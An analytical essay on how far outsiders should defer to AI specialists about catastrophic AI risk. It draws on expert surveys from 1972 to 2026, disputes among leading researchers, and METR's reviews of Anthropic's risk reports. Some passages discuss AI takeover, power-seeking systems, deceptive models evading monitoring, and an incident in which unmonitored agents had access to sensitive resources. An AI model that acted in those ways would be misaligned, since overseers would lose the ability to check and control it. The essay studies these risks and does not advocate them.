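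Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Another comparison concerns scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, knew it that well, so the 15% is probably three or four people.

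It is also unclear whether learning about alignment makes people worry or worry makes them learn about alignment. Safety researchers both worry and know the vocabulary, so even seven of them could produce much of the correlation in a sample this small.

In an experiment within Field's survey, respondents gave their opinions, read a short passage chosen at random, and then gave their opinions again. Three of the passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, so longer study of the field might still change people's minds. The survey also found that 51% of respondents agreed that drives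 for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, but many of them did not know the term, and teaching it to them would probably not have changed their views much.

A defender of the second premise could limit "specialists" to AI safety researchers, who do know the arguments. But this makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers.

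### What technical mastery settles

The most famous disagreement in the field is between people who know the technology well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun put the probability below 1% in 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, is also dismissive of the risk. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's independent assessment is above 50%. Hinton has explained that his better-known figure of 10% to 20% allows for the lower estimates of people he knows. If so, Hinton himself is deferring to other people, which reduces his estimate by more than half.

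The three prizewinners disagree about the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that understanding neural networks is not enough to judge it. Part of their dispute is technical. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, a claim researchers can test by building better models. But he also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, because evolution gave that desire to social animals and engineers need not give it to machines. That is a prediction about systems nobody has built, and the three still disagree after decades of designing neural networks.

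The supplement to Yudkowsky's book treats the split among AI developers as a sign that their field is immature. It argues that nearly every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built a bomb. Disagreement among AI developers is not reassuring, because they can build powerful systems without understanding how those systems work.

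This is a good reply to anyone who takes the lack of consensus as evidence of safety. The comparison with nuclear physics is less fair, because the physicists would have agreed about what the weapons would do in a war, but they had no special knowledge of whether there would be one. AI researchers might likewise agree that a superintelligent system with hostile goals would be dangerous, but they dispute whether anyone will build one and whether it would have such goals. Some of the contrast is real, though, because physicists could estimate the power of a bomb before anyone exploded it, whereas no AI researcher can calculate in advance what goals a model will have.

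The field's immaturity also gives readers less reason to trust its leaders, including the worried ones. The supplement accepts this and advises readers to assess the arguments themselves instead of counting experts. These four experts are split evenly, so counting them would not help. Large surveys of researchers are a better guide to the balance of opinion, but a majority can be wrong, just as a prizewinner can.

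Interviews show in more detail where specialists agree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research, and an intelligence explosion, in which such systems build better successors faster and faster until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

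Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The 25 are not typical researchers, because the interviewers found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on topics such as self-improving AI. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. Someone who thought the idea silly would have been less likely to be invited or to agree to an hour's interview. We can conclude that people who have thought about automated research take it seriously, but not what share of AI researchers do.

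The pattern of agreement is more informative than the total. The researchers largely expected AI to become very good at programming, then at mathematics and finally at AI development. Their predictions diverged after that point, and they also disagreed about the timing and what governments should do. This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because researchers get daily feedback on AI programming tools but none on an intelligence explosion.

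Some of the questions were not technical. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, a fifth expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend. (The paper's abstract counts 17 of the 25 as expecting more models to stay internal, apparently using a looser definition.) The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that releasing a model would help competitors, while the most common reason for expecting release was that companies need revenue and investment. One participant, the founder of a start-up, thought researchers paid too little attention to the labs' need to "raise another $20 billion every year", which an accountant might be better able to judge than an expert on neural networks.

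### Money and self-selection

Company employees own shares and safety researchers rely on donors who are worried about AI, which counts against the fourth premise, that specialists' interests do not distort their judgement. Executives who cite their own expertise have the largest stakes. Safety researchers also differ from their colleagues in that many chose the work after becoming worried about AI.

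Field's figures suggest that working in industry affects experts' views less than one might expect. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. There seem to have been only about 14 industry respondents, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3. They were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The gap between academics and safety researchers on catastrophic risks was 1.70, more than five times as large. Share options cannot explain that gap, because most of the academics presumably had none. Either safety researchers have learned something that the academics have not, or they held different views before they entered the field.

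Self-selection makes agreement among safety researchers less informative, though it doesn't make them wrong. Most people who enter a seminary already believe in God, so a survey of priests would tell us little about whether God exists. In Goldman's terms, suppose that only worried people become safety researchers and that nothing they learn changes their minds. They would then be equally worried whether or not the danger was real, so their worry should not change an outsider's estimate of the danger. The real effect is weaker, since some people enter the field for other reasons and some change their views. Selection also works in the opposite direction, because a researcher who thinks that frontier companies are endangering humanity may refuse to work for one, which leaves those companies with less worried employees.

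People who change their minds against their own interests provide better evidence. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers developing neural networks and became prominent critics only late in life, so they did not enter the field out of fear of AI. Their warnings also imply that their life's work may be dangerous, which is an unwelcome conclusion. But an outsider would also need to count the people who stopped worrying, and those who do so quietly rarely make the news.

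Companies can also provide evidence of sincerity by giving up money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange in October 2026 between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin's criticisms included the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting a Californian AI safety law and delaying the release of a powerful model. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Even if all were voluntary, they would show only that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger, and sincere people can still persuade themselves that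 their own company is the right one to build a dangerous technology.

Financial interests and self-selection both make it hard to treat any group of specialists as neutral. Financial interests are easier to identify, because an outsider can ask who owns shares and give their views less weight. Nobody can tell how worried each safety researcher would have been in another career, and in Field's small sample, the differences that self-selection might explain are much larger than those that financial interests might explain.

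### Expertise and access

An expert can have every relevant skill and still lack the evidence. AI companies keep many of their newest models, training records and incident reports private, so a professor of machine learning may know less about a frontier model than a junior employee of the company that built it. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, those at frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Access to private evidence may be one reason, but the company researchers might also have absorbed their employers' enthusiasm, and the interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations.

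METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its staff have reviewed non-public material from Anthropic since at least 2025, and Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment in early 2026. Comparing METR's conclusions with what the companies published shows how much difference access to non-public material makes.

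In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in October, using only the internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with the same skills but only the public version could not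 have discovered this.

A second example concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version of the August report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. Drawing on the private report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already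 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These findings surprised many specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz had no inside access but was not surprised because, he says, people inside the companies had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their work. Before relying on those reports, outsiders would have had to decide whether the insiders were exaggerating, since a company preparing to sell shares to the public has reasons to sound impressive.

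People with access to the evidence also need the expertise to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, but senators who received it would still need someone to explain what the evidence meant.

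METR's access creates a new need for deference among people who lack it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but cannot check the main reasons for them. Some of the public material is unflattering, including an incident, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. But readers cannot judge from the failures a company discloses how serious the withheld ones are.

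The question of interests therefore also applies to the evaluators. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. These are serious objections, but METR has not simply approved what it receives. METR (2026) concluded in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Such criticism makes METR's agreement with Anthropic on other points more credible. METR's silence on a subject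 is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact its reports and could have vetoed the October review.

### Deferring on technical premises only

The full argument for specialists fails because its premises are true of only some parts of an AI risk claim. A more defensible, weaker version is that an outsider should defer to specialists on the technical premises, preferably to those who have studied the particular question and seen the evidence, but should treat their overall estimates of the chance of catastrophe as informed opinions. For example, a legislator could rely on METR's judgement of whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model without adopting any METR employee's estimate of that chance.

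Deference of this limited kind still requires some judgement. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of building safe systems is partly about what companies would be willing to deploy, so it is not entirely technical. Specialists also disagree about purely technical questions. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, but the safety researchers were much more likely to think so than the others. When specialists are split like this, it is safer for an outsider to try the calculation with each side's answer than to pick the more famous side.

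Even if specialists agreed on every technical premise, estimates of the risk could still differ widely. Suppose they convinced everyone that companies will be able to build power-seeking systems, will have strong incentives to do so and will find safe systems much harder to make. Carlsmith's first three premises would then be certain. His own figures for the other three would give a risk of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 25%, while the superforecasters' medians would give 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.5%. AI researchers could help to narrow that gap, because how well a system can hide or copy itself affects how hard it would be to contain. But they have no such advantage in judging how governments would respond or in answering ethical questions.

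## How AI researchers' surveyed views of danger have changed

Researchers have polled AI specialists about the future of AI since the early 1970s, but most of these polls used different questions and different groups of people. The main exception is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares the first three surveys. The median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, was 5% in all three. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, and more of them wanted society to prioritize safety research.

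### Polls and panels before 2016

In 1972, Donald Michie, who founded one of Britain's first AI research groups, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. He reported their answers in *Nature* the next year. Most thought a computer would take decades to match the intelligence of an adult human. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

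Nobody can convert these words into percentages, and a takeover need not mean extinction. Even so, 50 years before ChatGPT's release, nearly half of the specialists who answered saw a serious risk of machines taking control. Specialists were therefore worried long before language models succeeded or companies began selling them.

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a meeting of leading researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. The panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, and recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. It did not publish votes or probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell how many members dissented. The members discussed the questions together first, so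 they did not reach their shared view independently.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people, of whom 170 replied. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst, which Müller and Bostrom described as an existential catastrophe, and 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance.

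The four groups gave very different answers. The 72 respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24% on average, and the 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI put it at 18%. The average was 8% among the 29 respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors and 6% among the 26 from the Greek AI society. People from the general-intelligence conferences made up 42% of the sample, which raised the overall average. If Müller and Bostrom had given each group equal weight, it would have been 14%.

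### Two polls in 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran the first ESPAI in the spring of 2016. They invited researchers who had presented papers in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They used nearly the same question as Müller and Bostrom, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Their stricter definition of human-level AI required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and an extremely good one a 20% chance. The combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

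The 18% figure for catastrophe from 2013 and the later 5% figure can't be compared directly, so they don't show that fear of catastrophe has fallen. The 18% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the 5% is a median. The surveys also covered different people.

A few months later, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, ran another poll. He thought that Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not represent the field, so he wrote to the 193 fellows of the AAAI, distinguished researchers honored by the society, and 80 replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six fellows (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Combining the last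 two groups, Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of respondents put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article ran under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed that it was imminent, and his argument did not depend on that. They compared Etzioni's complaint that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity.

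Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. The 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" could have included people who were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone in 2050. The first ESPAI supports them, because its respondents expected human-level AI to be about 45 years away, yet gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Neither side could cite this result because Grace and her colleagues did not publish it until May 2017.

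Etzioni's poll does support the narrower conclusion that a quarter of these distinguished researchers presumably saw no danger from superintelligence, since they thought it would never exist. His complaint about Müller and Bostrom's sample also had some merit, because the most-cited authors they surveyed were much less worried than the people they found at specialised conferences.

### Other teams' surveys in 2019 and 2022

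In the autumn of 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at the same two machine-learning conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 2% chance of being extremely bad and a 20% chance of being extremely good. The chance of an extremely bad outcome had been 5% in the 2016 ESPAI survey, and it recovered in the 2022 one. The dip could be a result of the looser definition of human-level AI that Zhang's team used, which required machines to do nearly all paid tasks instead of every task, or of other differences between the surveys.

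Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some respondents to the first ESPAI. The year by which the group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076. Few of the original respondents took part again, and the change could have been due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that experts' expected dates always get earlier.

In mid-2022, a team led by Julian Michael surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, and 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population responded. The team asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. This figure is not directly comparable with survey figures for extinction, because many people might survive such a war and respondents could decide for themselves how likely something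 had to be to count as plausible. Still, more than a third of respondents took the possibility of a vast catastrophe seriously before ChatGPT appeared.

### ESPAI in 2022 and 2023

The second ESPAI ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. AI Impacts again invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied. For the third wave, from 5 to 24 October 2023, it added four publication venues and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. Between the two waves, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

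The table compares the ESPAI results with those of the two other surveys that used a similar question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. A dash means that the main published results don't include the figure. Not everyone answered every question, and the 2022 figures for extremely bad outcomes come from 559 people.

| Fieldwork | Survey and respondents | Replies | Median for extremely bad | Mean for extremely bad | Share giving it at least 10% | 50% date for human-level AI |
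|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, four groups | 170 | – | 18% | – | 2040 |
| 2016 | ESPAI, authors from two conferences | 352 | 5% | – | – | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, authors from the same two conferences | 524 | 2% | – | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | ESPAI, authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 2060 |
| 2023 | ESPAI, authors from six venues | 2,778 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2047 |

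Only the three ESPAI rows belong to one series. Older articles may give 2059 as the date from the 2022 wave, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint).

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked more directly about extinction. It gave each respondent one randomly chosen version of the question, and all versions referred to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

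| Cause and deadline | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 41% |

The median for loss of control is twice the median for AI advances in general, even though extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the gap is much smaller than it looks. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general, so a difference of four percentage points doubled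 the median.

Respondents disagreed more than the combined answers suggest. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could accurately report from this survey both that most AI researchers expect AI to be good for humanity and that most see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

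Researchers were more widely concerned about other dangers. AI Impacts gave them 11 scenarios for the next 30 years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh. People may rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so this ranking is compatible with the extinction estimates.

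Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems that seek power. In the 2023 survey, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the best systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The trait that matters most to his argument, taking actions to attain power, was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance, though many respondents did not rule it out.

### What changed between the waves

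The largest change was in the expected date of human-level AI. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in the roughly 14 months between the second and third waves. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates given for this similar-sounding event were much later, with a 50% date of 2136 in the first wave, 2164 in the second and 2116 in the third. Both forecasts came closer after 2022, so the direction is more reliable than any particular year.

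Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 people answering in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the ten-point fall in that share is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The addition of four venues does not explain it well either, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The average probability given to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, which suggests that researchers' expectations had become a little more moderate overall.

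Researchers could expect human-level AI 13 years sooner without becoming more worried because AI Impacts asked them to assume that it would exist at some point. Given that assumption, an earlier date should raise the estimate only for someone who thinks that safety depends on having enough time to prepare. The date would matter more for the question about extinction within 100 years, which has no such assumption, but AI Impacts did not ask it before 2023.

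Researchers also became less optimistic, although their typical estimate of the probability of extinction stayed at 5%. The median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and it was still 10% in 2023.

Support for safety research grew much more than fear of catastrophe. The share of respondents who thought society should give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, with nearly all of the increase coming before ChatGPT. Someone can want more safety research without thinking the danger has grown, perhaps because they now think the work is useful or that powerful AI is no longer far off. Respondents also gave more weight than in 2016 to Russell's warning that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most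 important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

In 2022, 59% of researchers surveyed still said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said so in 2023. More than half of respondents also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so some must have held both views, as some of Field's respondents did. They might have had different fears in mind, or thought that the public was worried for the wrong reasons.

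AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is weak evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from not knowing the research, because if more knowledge usually made people worry, the gap would probably be larger. The evidence is indirect, since someone can think about superhuman machines for years without reading any safety research.

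Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than others and gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Seniority had little effect, so deferring only to the most experienced researchers would hardly change the typical estimate.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them because he thought they promoted the idea of existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A University College London survey that was 53% larger approached the subject differently. But disputes about framing matter less for changes over time, because a bias that was the same in every wave could distort the level of worry without creating a trend.

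### The unpublished 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in mid-2026. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in an online forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts' methods page, dated October 2025, described them as "coming soon" and had not changed by June 2026.

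Because of the delay, the series has no published result since October 2023. No later survey is an exact substitute, because none has used the same questions with the same kind of researcher. Anyone who says in late 2026 that AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction is reporting researchers' views from three years earlier, before most of the progress in AI agents and automated research.

### The surveys of 2026

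In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people planning to attend, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in that field and in AI safety. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median answer in the 2023 ESPAI.

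The organisers warn that the group is self-selected, so its answers are not evidence that expert opinion rose from 5% to 25%. The question also did not mention AI, so the answers include other dangers. One respondent said most of their estimate came from the later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

The median of the 59 leaders gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That is much sooner than ESPAI's respondents had expected machines to match people at everything. Among the leaders, who study the danger professionally, those who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk. But the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

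When the organisers asked the leaders how the field should change its priorities, 73% wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. The leaders leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The answers concern where to put additional resources, so they do not show which danger the leaders thought was greater.

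The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy specialists rather than AI researchers about how AI would be distributed and governed in 2035. Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with the technology. More than 70% thought a serious accident was most likely to trigger change.

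These specialists didn't estimate the risk of extinction, so their answers don't belong in the table, but they are relevant to the political premises in Carlsmith's argument. The foreign policy experts partly share his doubts about the world's response to early accidents. They expect an accident to prompt action, but they don't expect institutions to be ready for it.

A survey published in September asked national security professionals for the probabilities of specific disasters. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within 10 years, with no way to regain it. In ESPAI 2023, 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction,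 which would be far worse than 10 million deaths. But the researchers' question had no time limit, while the security professionals' question stopped at 2050, so the two results can't show which profession is more worried.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The statement was not a survey, and its list of signatures does not show how many colleagues disagreed or never saw it. The number of signatures is still significant because the request could eventually slow down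 the signatories' own employers, though they asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

In November a new survey of AI researchers found more support for restraint, with more than half favouring slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The nearest earlier figure comes from ESPAI 2023, in which respondents chose the speed of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower pace (5% "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower"), while 27% chose the current speed and 39% something faster.

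If both surveys had asked similar people the same question, their results would show support for slowing down rising by at least 15 percentage points in three years. Such a rise is plausible, and the employees' statement also suggests one, but the two results do not establish it. ESPAI asked about all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an option, while the 2026 result covers only the most capable models. A researcher who wanted medical AI to advance quickly but work on the largest models to stop could have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023 and joined the majority in 2026 without changing their mind.

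## Why surveys of AI researchers give different answers

Two large surveys suggest different levels of concern about catastrophe among AI researchers, but the teams behind them asked different questions and found their respondents in different ways. In October 2023, the median respondent to ESPAI gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In the summer of 2024, social scientists at University College London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Each team has criticised the other's methods.

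### The London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether public debate about AI reflects what researchers think. They collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They then emailed a random selection of 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors. Their sample therefore includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, whereas AI Impacts wrote only to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues.

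The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were unpaid. The team analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had doctorates and 81% were men. The questionnaire was only in English, which may be one reason just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

The 3% figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then revised these to 51 and coded all the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three. The table shows the four most common worries and some others relevant here.

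| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
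| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

No worry dominated, so every category looks small. About 126 people named existential risk, and more people named hype.

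The share of researchers counted as fearing loss of control over AI depends on how the coders defined their categories. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but put an answer about the eventual disempowerment of humans in a separate category. ESPAI's question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a fairer comparison with ESPAI would add at least some of the neighbouring categories. Because one answer could count in several categories, existential risk and alignment together come to at most 7.4%, and the last five rows of the table to at most 12%.

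In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of this coding and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment or control. But even 12% would be a small minority, so her main finding that most researchers have other worries still holds.

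O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. This is harder to accept, because 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define the term or specify a date, so some of the 51% may have had something modest or very distant in mind. But respondents who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

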